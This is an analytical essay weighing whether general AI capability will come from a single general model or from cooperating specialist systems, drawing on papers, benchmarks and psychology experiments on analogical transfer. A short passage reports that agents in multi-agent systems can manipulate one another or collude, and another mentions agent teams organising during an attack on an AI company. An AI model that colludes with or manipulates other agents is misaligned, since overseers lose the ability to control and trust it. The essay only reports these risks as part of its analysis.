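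LeCun and Hassabis disagree less than their language suggests. Both accept that finite systems specialize, and LeCun's co-authored reply describes the human ability to adapt as "incredible" within the range of tasks that evolution prepared us for. They disagree about whether that range is wide enough to be called "general". Psychologists define general intelligence using test scores, but *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) observes that the AI debate has largely ignored this definition. In January 2026, Fortune reported that LeCun and Hassabis had separately told audiences at Davos that the large language models of the time were not a path to human-level intelligence.

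### Adaptability in place of a stock of skills

Goldfeder and colleagues agree with Kilov that people aren't general, but for a different reason. Kilov finds that experts transfer little of their skill to neighboring fields, while Goldfeder and colleagues find that human abilities cover only a small fraction of all possible tasks. They are much more optimistic than Kilov about how people do within that range, where they think our great strength is learning new things.

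This leads them to reject generality as a goal. They would have one AI fold proteins and another fold laundry. They cite the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no single learning method is best for every problem. They also argue that resources are limited. If a system divides a fixed amount of energy $E$ equally among $N$ tasks, each task gets $E/N$, which approaches zero as $N$ grows. A specialist that spends all of $E$ on one task should do better on that task.

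The argument works against a system that is supposed to do every possible task. It is less convincing for the range of things people do, because related tasks can share what a system learns. Learning to read, for example, helps with law, medicine and cooking. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on several tasks can help when the tasks have a common structure, but warn that it can hurt when they compete for the same capacity.

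The best example that advocates of specialized AI give is AlphaFold, which greatly improved predictions of protein shapes because its developers built and trained it for that purpose. They also point to models that send requests to specialized groups of weights, but this is weaker support because the groups in a standard mixture of experts seldom correspond to fields such as medicine or law.

In place of AGI they propose "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence" (SAI), which could learn to outperform people at any task people can do, and could also learn useful tasks that people can't do. It wouldn't need to have these skills in advance. They measure progress by how quickly a system learns a new skill.

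Suppose one system has 1,000 skills and needs a year to learn another, while a second has only 10 but learns a new one every day. Counting skills would put the first far ahead. On the SAI measure, the second is 365 times better, and if both keep learning, it will also have more skills in less than three years. Kilov describes his archipelago as having an enormous stock of skills, but he doesn't state how fast it learns new ones.

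LeCun has since gone further. The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"* reports his view that real intelligence shows in solving new problems without prior training, not in accumulated knowledge or skills. By that standard, even a perfect collection of specialist skills wouldn't be intelligent, and a system that learned each new skill in a day would still have to show that it could solve new problems before any training.

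Goldfeder and colleagues describe SAI as closest to Chollet's definition of intelligence, though they object to his use of the word "general" and to his advice to measure AI against people. Another difference is that Chollet's formula counts how much information a system needs, while theirs counts time. A company could halve the time by buying more chips, without improving the learning method. But they say elsewhere that efficiency under realistic resource limits matters, so a fair test would presumably give every system the same computing power.

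Goldfeder and colleagues also criticize OpenAI's definition of AGI, which is outperforming people at most economically valuable work, because testing it would require an ever-growing list of tasks. Their own proposal has a similar problem, since researchers would have to watch a system learn a wide sample of the tasks people can do to show that it can adapt to any of them. Researchers would also have to decide which tasks beyond human ability are useful enough to include, which the proposal leaves open.

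A system that could learn to beat people at everything people do would satisfy many ordinary ideas of AGI and go beyond some of them. To that extent, the proposal mostly renames the goal. But it does change what developers should look for, because a system that learns quickly, even with few skills, would be much more of an advance than another finished specialist.

SAI could supply the adaptable learner that the archipelago lacks. That learner could produce a protein specialist and a laundry specialist, which could then work separately, each with its own weights. Goldfeder and colleagues don't commit to this design, but they reject the idea that one model or architecture should do everything. They expect adaptation to need a hierarchy of different models. Some would learn from unlabeled data, and some would be "world models", which predict what will happen next so that a system can plan.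 For demanding work such as medicine, they recommend building the strongest specialists available and, where necessary, combining them into systems "whose coordination is engineered rather than assumed".

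## The case that general capability will come from many cooperating systems

The idea of a collection that trains new specialists when it needs them is older than Kilov's archipelago. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer K. Eric Drexler described "comprehensive AI services", systems that each perform a bounded task, such as translating a document or designing a circuit. One of these services is making new services. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) summarizes his view as a prediction that superintelligent capabilities are more likely to come from coordinating such services than from a single agent.

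His forecast depends on the services that make other services, not on how human intelligence works. Most of the system's generality would lie in those services, and one large model might end up doing most of their work.

### Patchwork AGI

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind think general capability could also appear without anyone planning it. In their "patchwork AGI" hypothesis, a network of agents reaches general capability even though each agent falls well short of it.

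The hypothesis starts from the observation that AI skills are uneven. A model can solve a problem that would challenge someone with a PhD and then make an embarrassing mistake on an easy one. Developers add to this unevenness when they build a harness for one field, because steps that help an agent in that field may hinder it elsewhere. Agents also differ in the tools and data they can use.

Delegation makes these differences useful. Tomašev and colleagues give the example of a financial report. Agent A, the orchestrator, asks Agent B to search for market news and company filings. Agent C extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings, and Agent D runs code to look for trends in those figures. Agent A then combines the results into a summary. None of the four could have produced the report alone, so the ability to analyze a company's finances belongs to the group.

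But the agents in this example differ mainly in their tools. A single model with a search engine, a document reader and a way to run code could do the work of all four. The example would be more convincing if the agents had expertise in different subjects, such as insurance accounting and Brazilian tax law.

Agents from different companies also need a common way to find one another and exchange requests. Tomašev and colleagues point to two recent standards: the Model Context Protocol, which connects AI systems to outside data and tools, and Agent2Agent, which lets agents communicate. They think such standards may contribute as much to general capability as improvements in the agents themselves. A better orchestrator could suddenly increase the network's capability, because it would make better use of existing agents. The network might not need a central orchestrator if agents can find and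 hire one another.

The network's density depends on transaction costs, which include the effort of finding an agent, connecting to it and checking its work. If these costs are high, companies will use few agents and the network will stay sparse. If common standards bring them close to zero, the network could grow very quickly. Tomašev and colleagues compare this with the adoption of electricity and information technology, when measured productivity fell at first and businesses had to reorganize before they saw large gains.

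A dense network helps only if some agent in it has the missing skill. Tomašev and colleagues note that many agents may be copies of one model, which they consider an advantage because copies are less likely to work against each other. But copies also share the same weaknesses, so the agents that cooperate most easily may be the least able to supply skills the others lack. If the underlying model can't tell a sound legal argument from a bad one, asking a thousand copies won't fix that.

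People could fill some of the gaps. Tomašev and colleagues would still call the network a patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if it set its own objectives and hired people only for narrow or physical tasks.

The Google DeepMind researchers suggest testing for a patchwork AGI by looking for a network that routinely solves problems none of its members can solve alone, in enough different fields. According to a Russian news report on their proposal, *Учёные Google DeepMind предложили готовить защиту от коллективного сверхинтеллекта* (2026), they acknowledge that there is no convincing evidence of such a system yet. They also accept that AGI may arrive as one model. Their main argument for acting now is that agent networks are already becoming more complex, so safety rules should be ready before the networks become unmanageable.

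### Where a group's ability comes from

Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026), in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, an essay for the DeepMind Institute, also think AGI may come from societies of agents. They put less weight on the skills of individual agents. *Agent networks* (Neely, 2026) quotes their claim that collective intelligence will lie in the "embedded rules, procedures, precedents, and feedback mechanisms" that connect the agents.

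Medicine has many rules of this kind. Suppose a clinic requires a named doctor to follow up every abnormal blood test. The rule could save the woman with low sodium even if her doctors are no better at diagnosis than before. It would also keep working after her GP retires, because it belongs to the clinic.

Neely writes that Bratton and colleagues go further, saying that performance isn't tied directly to whether a person, an AI or a group fills a role. That seems too strong. First-year medical students in the same clinic would follow up the same blood test, but few of them would think of Addison's disease. Procedures can make sure that somebody looks at a problem, but that person still has to understand it.

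Researchers could separate the contributions of the models and the rules by changing each while keeping the other fixed. Bratton and colleagues claim that a good harness can often outperform a nominally smarter single model. Measured comparisons could test this claim.

*Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026) applies the same idea inside a single model. It describes a "society of thought" that debates inside every reasoning model, meaning a language model that works through a problem before it answers. If such internal debates count as societies, even an AGI with one set of weights would confirm the forecast. The forecast is therefore relevant to the choice between one system and many only if it refers to separate models or agents.

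### A mathematical argument for specialists

Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, try to prove that systems of specialists learn far more efficiently than single models. They assume the world contains $K$ kinds of task. Each input is a list of $D$ numbers, but the inputs for any one task vary in only $d$ ways, where $d$ is much smaller than $D$. For example, photographs of one face turning from left to right may each contain a million pixel values, but a single number, the angle of the face, describes how they differ.

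The first part of the proof concerns what Liao and colleagues call the "Average Trap". Let $\theta$ stand for a model's weights, $\theta_k$ for the best weights for task $k$, and $\alpha_k$ for the share of problems that belong to that task. The single model's average loss, or error, is then roughly

$$\sum_k \alpha_k L_k(\theta_k)+\frac{1}{2}\sum_k \alpha_k(\theta-\theta_k)^{\top}H_k(\theta-\theta_k)$$

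The first sum is the loss that perfect specialists would have. The second is the penalty for compromise, where $H_k$ measures how quickly the loss on task $k$ rises as the weights move away from their best values. Suppose a model has only one weight, which should be 1 for the first task and 3 for the second, and the loss is the squared distance from the right value. If the tasks are equally common, the best compromise is 2, with a loss of 1 on each task, while two specialists would have no loss.

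This argument depends on the assumption that each task has its own best weights. A large network usually has many sets of weights that perform equally well on a task, and some of them may suit the other tasks too. For instance, it could use different weights for law and chemistry, since the question indicates the subject. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that real networks are more complicated than their assumption, but argue that the penalty remains whenever tasks pull the weights in conflicting directions. However, two tasks can conflict early in training and still both be solved by the end. The next part of the proof also assumes a model large enough to fit all its training data, and such a model wouldn't have to compromise between tasks on that data.

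That part compares how quickly errors fall as the number of training examples, $N$, grows. Leaving out constants, Liao and colleagues estimate

$$E_{\text{single}}\approx N^{-1/D},\qquad E_{\text{specialists}}\approx K\,N^{-1/d}$$

Suppose there are 10 tasks, with $D=20$ and $d=4$, and we want an error of 0.1. The single model needs $10^{20}$ examples and the specialists need $10^{8}$, a trillion times fewer.

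Nearly all of this advantage comes from assuming that the specialists can use the fact that each task varies in only four ways, while the single model has to learn as if the same data could lie anywhere in 20 dimensions. A single model can use that fact too, even if it is just a program that stores every example and answers a new question by copying the answer to the most similar one. The program treats every input as a list of 20 numbers, but if the examples vary in only four ways, the distance to the nearest one shrinks at the fast, four-dimensional rate as examples are added. As long as inputs for different tasks don't look alike, this program needs about as much data as the specialists, and it doesn't need a router.

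The comparison also assumes at first that the router makes almost no mistakes. Liao and colleagues later account for misrouting by multiplying the chance of choosing the wrong specialist by the harm it does. By their estimate, a neural-network router that goes from 10 specialists to 1,000 needs 100 times as many training examples to keep the same error rate. A router based on decision trees, which sort inputs through a series of simple questions, seems to need only about nine times as many. But that figure assumes the tree stays the same size. A single tree needs at least 1,000 endpoints to choose among 1,000 specialists, and the bound behind the estimate grows with the number of endpoints, so most of the advantage disappears.

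Liao and colleagues conclude that there is a best number of specialists, somewhere between too few and too many. Their formula doesn't support this. It adds the misrouting cost, which rises with $K$, to a term for the specialists' own errors:

$$E\leq\frac{KC}{N^{1/d}}+\text{misrouting cost}$$

They label the first term as decreasing with $K$, but it increases if $N$, $d$ and the constant $C$ stay fixed. The total is therefore lowest with the fewest specialists. Dividing the work more finely might make each task simpler and so reduce $d$, which would make the conclusion hold, but the formula doesn't include that effect.

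The tasks may also have a lot in common. In an appendix, Liao and colleagues let $\gamma$ be the share of structure that all tasks have in common and estimate how much data the specialists need relative to the single model:

$$\frac{N_{\text{specialists}}}{N_{\text{single}}}\approx K^{d}\,\varepsilon^{(1-\gamma)(D-d)}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the target error. In the example with 10 tasks, the specialists' advantage drops from a factor of a trillion to a factor of 10,000 when the tasks share half of their structure, and disappears when they share three-quarters. Liao and colleagues say that the advantage survives any overlap short of 100%, but this holds only if the target error is small enough. People's jobs overlap considerably, since most use language, arithmetic and a basic understanding of other people.

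The last part of the proof moves from routers to networks in which agents pass work to one another. Each agent's error matters in proportion to how strongly the final result depends on that agent's work. If ten agents work in a chain and each doubles the errors it receives, the first agent's error grows 512-fold by the end. In the financial report, if Agent C mistakes thousands of dollars for millions, Agent D will still calculate the right growth rates, but Agent A will report revenue that is a thousand times too high. Liao and colleagues recommend adding checks after long chains and before important decisions, which is sensible whether or not specialists learn faster.

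They also blame the frequent failures of today's multi-agent systems on poor design. That may often be correct, but their theorem requires only that the total amplification of errors be finite, so a system that amplifies errors by a factor of 512 would still meet the requirement. To test the theory, someone would have to use it to predict which designs will succeed before running them.

### Societies of domain-specific models

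In *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI*, Belova, Kansal and colleagues (2026) propose building small language models, with perhaps 3 to 32 billion parameters, that are each superhuman in one field. A lightweight general model would coordinate them. If asked to evaluate a new drug, it would send the legal questions to one specialist and the biochemistry to another, and the specialists would then reconcile their findings.

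Belova and colleagues think that language models reason deeply only in fields like mathematics and programming, where people already have precise abstractions. Other fields would need something similar, such as a knowledge graph (a network of recorded facts). If a graph records that a drug blocks an enzyme and that the enzyme breaks down a hormone, a program can generate a question about how the drug affects the hormone, along with an answer it can check. Training on many such questions would teach a small model to combine facts as well as recall them.

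These specialists would be less isolated than the modules in Kilov's archipelago, because shared abstractions would also help them work together. But the method depends on writing down the important knowledge. If Kilov is right that expertise consists mostly of patterns stored through practice, much of what a good surgeon or negotiator knows may never get into a graph.

Belova and colleagues cite experiments in which modular networks needed far fewer examples than ordinary ones, provided the modules matched the structure of the task. The results support a modest version of the argument by Liao and colleagues, in which the benefit comes from dividing the problem correctly. They don't show that the modules have to be separate models, and someone still has to find the right division.

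They expect a growing library of specialists to approach the breadth of AGI. If the specialists could outperform a single general model in every field, that model would be redundant. They also rely heavily on their lightweight orchestrator, which must detect when a question about a drug is partly a legal one.

### Cheaper parts and the cost of coordinating them

Cost is another argument for specialists. Tomašev and colleagues point out that the most capable models are too expensive for most tasks, so businesses often choose cheaper ones that are good enough. Suppose a company sends 1,000 requests to a large model at 10 cents each, for a total of $100. If a small model can handle 900 of them at 1 cent each and the large model handles the rest, the total falls to $19.

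Separate parts are also easier to upgrade. When the tax code changes, a company can replace its specialist tax model without retraining the one that handles employment law. It would still have to test whatever relies on the tax model's answers, but Belova and colleagues are right that this should cost much less than retraining a giant model.

Specialists can also learn from knowledge that no central developer has. Belova and colleagues note that many organizations keep valuable documents private, so general models never learn from them. A hospital might train a specialist on records that it would never give to an AI company. Tomašev and colleagues add that markets can combine such scattered knowledge through prices, without anyone collecting it in one place. The argument from private knowledge may be the most durable of the economic arguments, because organizations would still have reasons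 for secrecy if general models became cheaper. But the hospital could also give a general model temporary access to its records, so the argument supports keeping data separate more clearly than it supports building separate models.

Coordination can use up these savings. In the example with 1,000 requests, the company saves $81, or 8.1 cents per request. If routing and checking cost more than that, the company would do better to use the large model for everything. It would also lose the saving if it had to correct 45 mistakes, at $2 each, that the large model would have avoided.

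The problem can get worse as a system grows. If every agent has to communicate with every other, 10 agents have 45 connections and 100 agents have 4,950. With a central coordinator, 100 agents would need only 100 connections, and Tomašev and colleagues expect AI to benefit more from this arrangement than human organizations do. A software coordinator can communicate with all the agents directly and quickly, so it needs fewer layers of management. But it also has to understand what all of them send back.

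Tim Genewein of Google DeepMind treats large groups of agents as one of four routes from AGI to something more capable. *Что будет после AGI* (2026), a Russian summary of his essay, says that cooperation has improved results on some tasks in early experiments, but coordination losses grow with the number of agents. Agents can also spread errors, manipulate one another or collude. Naam, in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, argues that running more agents in parallel mainly saves time, and that the gains on harder problems shrink quickly. His argument is mostly about copies of the same models, so it doesn't settle whether agents with different knowledge would do better.

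Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* describes how hundreds of OpenAI agents organized themselves into teams during an attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. In September, OpenAI announced that 10,000 agents had solved a famous mathematical problem in a few days. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, says the company now sometimes trains its models alongside other agents, gives them tools for exchanging messages and encourages them to pursue goals together. Because these agents learned to cooperate through one company's training, the examples don't settle whether a patchwork AGI could get useful cooperation from specialists that many companies had built separately.

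## The case that one general model will absorb the specialists

A company that trains agents to work together could go further and train one model with all their skills. On this forecast, separate specialists are a stage in AI's development that lasts until a general model does their work at least as well.

### The Bitter Lesson

The forecast owes much to *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a short essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton. Sutton looks back over 70 years of AI research and finds the same sequence in one field after another. Researchers build their own knowledge of a field into a program, which helps at first. Progress then levels off, and a more general method that uses far more computing power overtakes the program. Sutton attributes this to the falling cost of computation. Researchers who assume a fixed amount of computing power have to supply knowledge instead, but much more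 computing power becomes available in slightly more time than a typical project takes.

The program that beat Kasparov at chess in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. Go followed the same pattern about 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical models beat methods that drew on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, from the news site Transformer, describes a medical program from the 1970s. Researchers asked doctors how they spotted bacterial infections and turned the answers into hundreds of if-then rules, but the program lacked whatever the doctors couldn't put into words.

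Sutton argues for a way to build systems but says little about how broad they should be. The chess program that beat Kasparov couldn't do anything else. A developer who trained a separate network for every profession, each on plenty of data, would also be following his advice. The part of his essay most relevant to specialists is its warning against building in "how we think we think". Humans came up with the division of knowledge into medicine, law and accounting, and a model that finds its own way to divide the work might do better.

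### Agents and tools

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern compares AIs that only answer questions with AIs that act. He expects agents to become more intelligent as well as more useful, because they can choose which data to learn from, how long to work on a hard case and what to try next.

Suppose a drug starts to work at some unknown dose between 0 and 1, and a learner wants to locate that dose to within $\varepsilon=0.001$. If somebody else picks the doses at random, the learner needs roughly $1/\varepsilon=1{,}000$ trials. If the learner picks each dose itself, it can halve the remaining range every time, so it needs only

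$$\log_2\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\approx 10$$

Gwern's example is AlphaGo, which first learned Go from records of human games. It reached superhuman strength only after it played against itself and explored positions missing from those records. In medicine, a doctor who can order the next blood test is an agent, while a consultant who can only comment on a fixed set of test results is closer to a tool.

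Gwern also points out that the slowest step limits any process. If human approval takes half the time, even infinitely fast software can only double the speed. Handoffs between specialists create the same kind of limit, though software can make them much shorter than a hospital referral.

But AlphaGo was an agent with a single skill, and an orchestrator that calls narrow models is an agent too. Gwern's argument therefore supports having one controlling process, which could still use many sets of weights.

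### Why the skills might belong in one network

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, argues more directly for unified systems in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), a response to Drexler's forecast. He thinks many complex tasks don't split into parts. His example is writing the response itself, which required him to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, revise it as he wrote, and draw on wide background knowledge. He couldn't see how one service would form that impression and hand it to another that writes essays.

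A referral letter contains only what its writer thought was relevant. If a GP writes to a psychiatrist about a woman's low mood and leaves out her low sodium, the psychiatrist has little reason to think of Addison's disease. A single doctor who knew both fields would have all the evidence at once.

Ngo also argues that people use most of the same mental faculties for most tasks, so it would be wasteful for every service to have its own. Suppose language, arithmetic and everyday reasoning together take 90 units of training, and each profession takes another 10. Training ten specialists from scratch takes $10\times(90+10)=1{,}000$ units, while training one model in all ten professions takes $90+10\times10=190$. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* argues that Drexler's report neglected foundation models, which are large models that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many uses.

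However, a developer could train the shared part once, make ten copies and teach each copy one profession. That also takes 190 units. Shared faculties are a good reason to start from a common model, but they don't show that the developer should merge the ten copies back into one. The case for merging them depends more on problems that cross several fields, and on new tasks, which Ngo thinks a unified system could pick up quickly without retraining.

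Ngo accepts that an AGI might have modules inside it, but he objects to modules whose roles people have to specify or understand, because he expects training to find better ones. He was also sympathetic to the idea that AI services would replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman AGI.

### General models that caught up

The International Mathematical Olympiad sets six hard problems worth seven points each. In 2024, Google DeepMind tried them with two specialist systems, AlphaGeometry 2 for geometry and AlphaProof for formal proofs that a computer can check. According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), the systems together scored 28 out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. They solved a problem that only five contestants solved, but neither of the two combinatorics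 problems.

In 2025, a version of Google's general model Gemini reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad with a score of 35, as Luong and Lockhart (2025) report in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*. A year earlier, experts had to translate the problems into formal languages for Google's specialist systems and translate the proofs back, and the systems took two to three days. Gemini needed no translation because it read the official problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language, and it finished within the contestants' limit of 4.5 hours.

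The two scores come from different problems, so the seven-point difference is only a rough guide. This version of Gemini was a generalist, but it also had a good deal of preparation for the contest: extra training on theorem-proving data, access to a curated collection of good solutions, and hints about how to approach olympiad problems.

Coding in 2026 offers a closer comparison. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* reports that GPT-5.4, a general model, scored 57.7% on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering, against 56.8% for the company's coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4 Thinking and Pro* calls the improvement in coding modest, and a gap of 0.9 points is weak evidence that the generalist codes better. But GPT-5.4 scored no lower than the coding model despite its breadth. On GDPval, which compares AI with professionals in 44 occupations, GPT-5.4 matched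 or beat the professionals in 83.0% of comparisons, and the coding model did so in 70.9%.

GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, wasn't very narrow. It tied with the earlier general model GPT-5.2 on GDPval and was far better at operating a computer, scoring 74.0% to GPT-5.2's 47.3%. Techzine's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4* describes GPT-5.4 as combining the coding model's abilities with better reasoning and knowledge work. OpenAI may just have moved one general model's strengths into the next.

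### Medical models

Medicine allows a cleaner test because developers often make a medical model by training a general model further on medical material, and researchers can then compare the two. In *Medmarks* (2026), the medical versions beat their originals on most datasets. *CareMedEval dataset* (2025), which tests the critical reading of biomedical articles, found a significant difference in only one pair of models. Medical training seems to help, but not on every kind of task.

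A newer general model can also erase the gain from specializing. *Medmarks* reports that Qwen3 30B-A3B, a general model, narrowly overtook an older medical model on one group of tests, with an average win rate of 0.559 against 0.552. The medical model stayed ahead on open-ended tasks, by 0.476 to 0.413.

Medical models do worse than the strongest general ones. *LiveMedBench* (2026) tested 38 models and found that GPT-5.2 scored 39.2%, well ahead of the best medical model. The paper says medical models do well for their size, since MedGemma, with 27 billion parameters, scored 5.9%, close to the 6.4% of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general model. But Qwen3-14B, a general model about half MedGemma's size, scored 15.4%.

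On one set of questions in *HealMed* (2026), a multilingual test, Claude Sonnet 5 averaged about 71% and the medical model HuatuoGPT-o1-72B averaged 61.3%. The medical model still did slightly better than DeepSeek-V3, a general model, which averaged 60.9%.

The best general models are usually newer or larger than the medical ones, so these results don't show that breadth itself helps with medicine. *Medmarks* predicts that medical training will improve the best general models too. If so, a specialist would again have the highest score, at least until the next general model came out.

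Specialists still lead on some tasks. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), experts judged answers to questions from real clinical work and ranked OpenEvidence, a service for doctors, first on each quality they assessed. A commercial service may combine a model with search tools or other models, so a single specialist model may not explain the result. The wider evidence is also disputed. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) cites a study in which general models outperformed specialized clinical tools on medical benchmarks, along with a reply that such limited benchmarks can't support much of a conclusion.

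Transformer reports that Waymo's driving AI has driven more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions more in simulation. Language models have learned from an enormous amount of writing about cars but still can't drive one. A general model might eventually absorb this skill, but its developer would need a comparable source of driving experience, which text doesn't provide.

### Turning specialists into one generalist

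The Chinese company DeepSeek trains specialist models so that one general model can learn what they do. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes how the company starts with a single general model and trains a separate version for each of six fields, including mathematics, programming, logical reasoning and searching for information. It trains them with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training favors the ones that earn a high reward. The specialists then produce examples from their fields, and DeepSeek trains one model on all of them. This is a form of distillation, training one model to reproduce what others can do.

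DeepSeek reports that models trained on these examples perform only slightly worse than the specialists, and that further reinforcement learning effectively closes the gap. *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* (2026) names Qwen3.5-Omni as another model whose developers trained specialists and distilled them into a generalist.

For its next model, DeepSeek changed the last step. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a student model that writes its own answers and learns from the predictions that more than ten specialist teachers would make at each point. Training reduces

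$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_{i=1}^{N}w_i\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi_{\text{student}}\,\|\,\pi_i\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of teachers, $w_i$ is the weight that DeepSeek gives to teacher $i$, and each $\pi$ is a model's set of probabilities for the next token. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. Suppose there are two possible next words. If the student gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the teacher gives each 0.5, the difference is

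$$0.8\ln\frac{0.8}{0.5}+0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.5}\approx 0.19$$

It falls to zero when the two models agree. Because the student works from its own answers, it gets corrections for the mistakes it actually makes.

This method still involves referral, because the student should learn mathematics from the mathematics teacher and code from the coding teacher. But the referral happens during training, when DeepSeek sorts the training samples by teacher. The finished model has learned from all the teachers, so it doesn't need a router to choose among them.

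DeepSeek-V4 even does some of a referrer's work. Chat services often use a small separate model to determine whether a question needs a web search, and that model has to process the whole conversation even though the main model will process it too. In DeepSeek-V4, special markers make the main model do such jobs itself, including identifying a question's subject, and it can reuse the computation it has already done. This saves time, and the developers don't have to maintain another model.

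Distillation supports the forecast that users will end up with one model, but it also suggests that specialization can be useful in building that model. DeepSeek says that averaging the specialists' weights, or training one model on all the fields at once through reinforcement learning, often makes performance worse. Its earlier report said that mixed training balanced the fields effectively, but DeepSeek-V4 replaced that stage entirely.

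Advocates of specialists can cite this as evidence of interference, the conflict between tasks that Liao and colleagues describe in their "Average Trap". But if one student model can learn nearly all of its teachers' skills, those skills can coexist in one set of weights. The conflict would then arise mostly while a model is learning them.

These are DeepSeek's own findings, and most of the fields it names have answers that software can check. The findings don't show whether one model could absorb a surgeon's judgment as easily. The specialists also began as copies of one general model, so the process went from a generalist to specialists and back to a generalist. A developer may have to repeat the specialist stage to add another difficult field.

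### What a general factor in test scores would mean

If one model can hold many skills without much conflict, a stronger model should do better at most things. DeepSeek's untuned base models fit this pattern. The larger V4 model scored higher than V3.2 on 21 of 24 tests, which covered general knowledge, Chinese exams, mathematics, code and long documents. One exception was a coding test, where the score fell from 63.9 to 59.2.

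Researchers can summarize such a pattern with a general factor, a statistical factor that accounts for the tendency of scores on different tests to rise and fall together. Suppose they give $n$ tests to many models and every pair of tests has the same positive correlation, $r$. The largest common component then accounts for this share of the variation in standardized scores:

$$\frac{1+(n-1)r}{n}$$

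If every pair of ten tests has a correlation of 0.6, the first principal component accounts for 64% of the variance in standardized scores. We could then learn a lot from a single number about how a model is likely to do on all ten.

A large general factor would show that developers can usually improve many skills together, but not that one skill helps another. Suppose several companies each built ten unconnected specialists, and richer companies built better specialists of every kind. A collection that scored well on one skill would tend to score well on the others, so even Kilov's archipelago could have a general factor.

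The result also depends on which systems the researchers include. A comparison of general language models leaves out AlphaFold and driving systems, which are excellent at one thing and would score nothing on a law exam. To find out whether training on law helps a model with medicine, researchers would have to train two models with the same budget and the same medical data, leaving law out of one.

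### Cost and borrowed skills

A mixture of experts can make a single model cheaper to run, as in Mixtral. The larger DeepSeek-V4 model uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters for each token, and the smaller version uses 13 billion. The smaller version stores less knowledge but performs comparably on reasoning tasks when given more time to reason. Pressure to cut costs can therefore produce smaller generalists as well as specialists, though a narrow model may still be cheapest for a company that needs the same simple task done millions of times.

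A general model can also use a specialized tool instead of learning a skill itself. *How AGI could end up being many different specialized AI's* gives the example of an early version of ChatGPT that played chess worse than a beginner and often made nonsensical moves. If it passed its opponent's moves to Stockfish, a chess program, and relayed the replies, it would play better than any human. A language model could use AlphaFold in the same way, by sending it a protein's sequence and explaining the structure it returns. The user would deal with only one system, even though the specialist kept its own weights.

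Google DeepMind has kept developing AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry since Gemini passed their olympiad score. Luong and Lockhart expect the most useful systems to combine fluent language with rigorous reasoning, including proofs in formal languages. A general model may write a convincing proof that contains a mistake, but a formal proof checker can test every step. The checker therefore remains useful even after a general model becomes better at mathematics than the specialist systems.

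## How far human expertise carries over to new problems

Kilov's archipelago depends on the factual claim that human skill seldom carries over from one kind of problem to another. His evidence comes from several decades of experiments, most of which he describes in a sentence or two. The original studies support much of what he says about the skills people already have. They provide less evidence about how well people learn new ones, and one of them found nearly the opposite of what he reports.

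### The tumor and the fortress

In *Analogical Problem Solving*, Gick and Holyoak (1980) asked students how a doctor could destroy a stomach tumor with rays. Rays strong enough to kill the tumor would also kill the healthy tissue in their path, while weaker rays would harm neither. A good answer is to aim several weak rays at the tumor from different directions, so that they add up only there. Only 4 of 50 students thought of this without help.

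Other students first read about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Mines on the roads will explode under a large force but not under a small group, so he divides his army and sends small groups down different roads to arrive together. When the researchers told 47 students to use this story, 76% found at least part of the answer to the tumor problem.

In another experiment, 27 students memorized the fortress story and two irrelevant ones for what seemed to be a memory test, then worked on the tumor problem. Twelve of them got a hint that one of the stories might help, and 11 of those found the answer. Only 3 of the 15 without a hint did. Two of those three gave incomplete answers and said they hadn't considered using the stories, so perhaps only one student noticed the analogy unprompted. The groups were small, but Bauernschmidt later replicated the benefit of a hint in *Analogical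 problem solving and prospective memory*.

The students without a hint remembered the fortress story just as well as those given one, recalling about 34 of its 43 statements compared with 32. The hint didn't say which story was relevant or how to use it. Most of the students who failed therefore knew what they needed and could probably have applied it, but didn't think to try. Kilov suggests that people miss such analogies because they lack the subject knowledge to recognize the kind of problem they have. More knowledge might well have helped, but Gick and Holyoak assigned the hint at random, so the students who succeeded presumably knew no more about medicine than those who failed.

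Still, finding the right memory may be the hardest part outside a laboratory. A student with the hint had only three stories to check, while a doctor has thousands of memories that could be relevant and nobody to narrow them down. Students without the hint had the relevant knowledge, an "island" in Kilov's terms, but nothing to direct them to it.

The setting may have made the analogy harder to notice, because students trying to memorize a story may concentrate on its wording and pay little attention to the general's strategy. In a further experiment without the two irrelevant stories, 43% of 37 students solved the tumor problem before getting a hint, but the groups were too small to rule out chance as the cause of the improvement.

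Analogies can also mislead. When Gick and Holyoak asked students to make their own plans for the general, 24 suggested sending small groups down one road, one after another. Ten of these 24 then proposed spreading the rays out over time, compared with 3 of the other 21. That plan fails because the rays would still affect the healthy tissue as much as the tumor.

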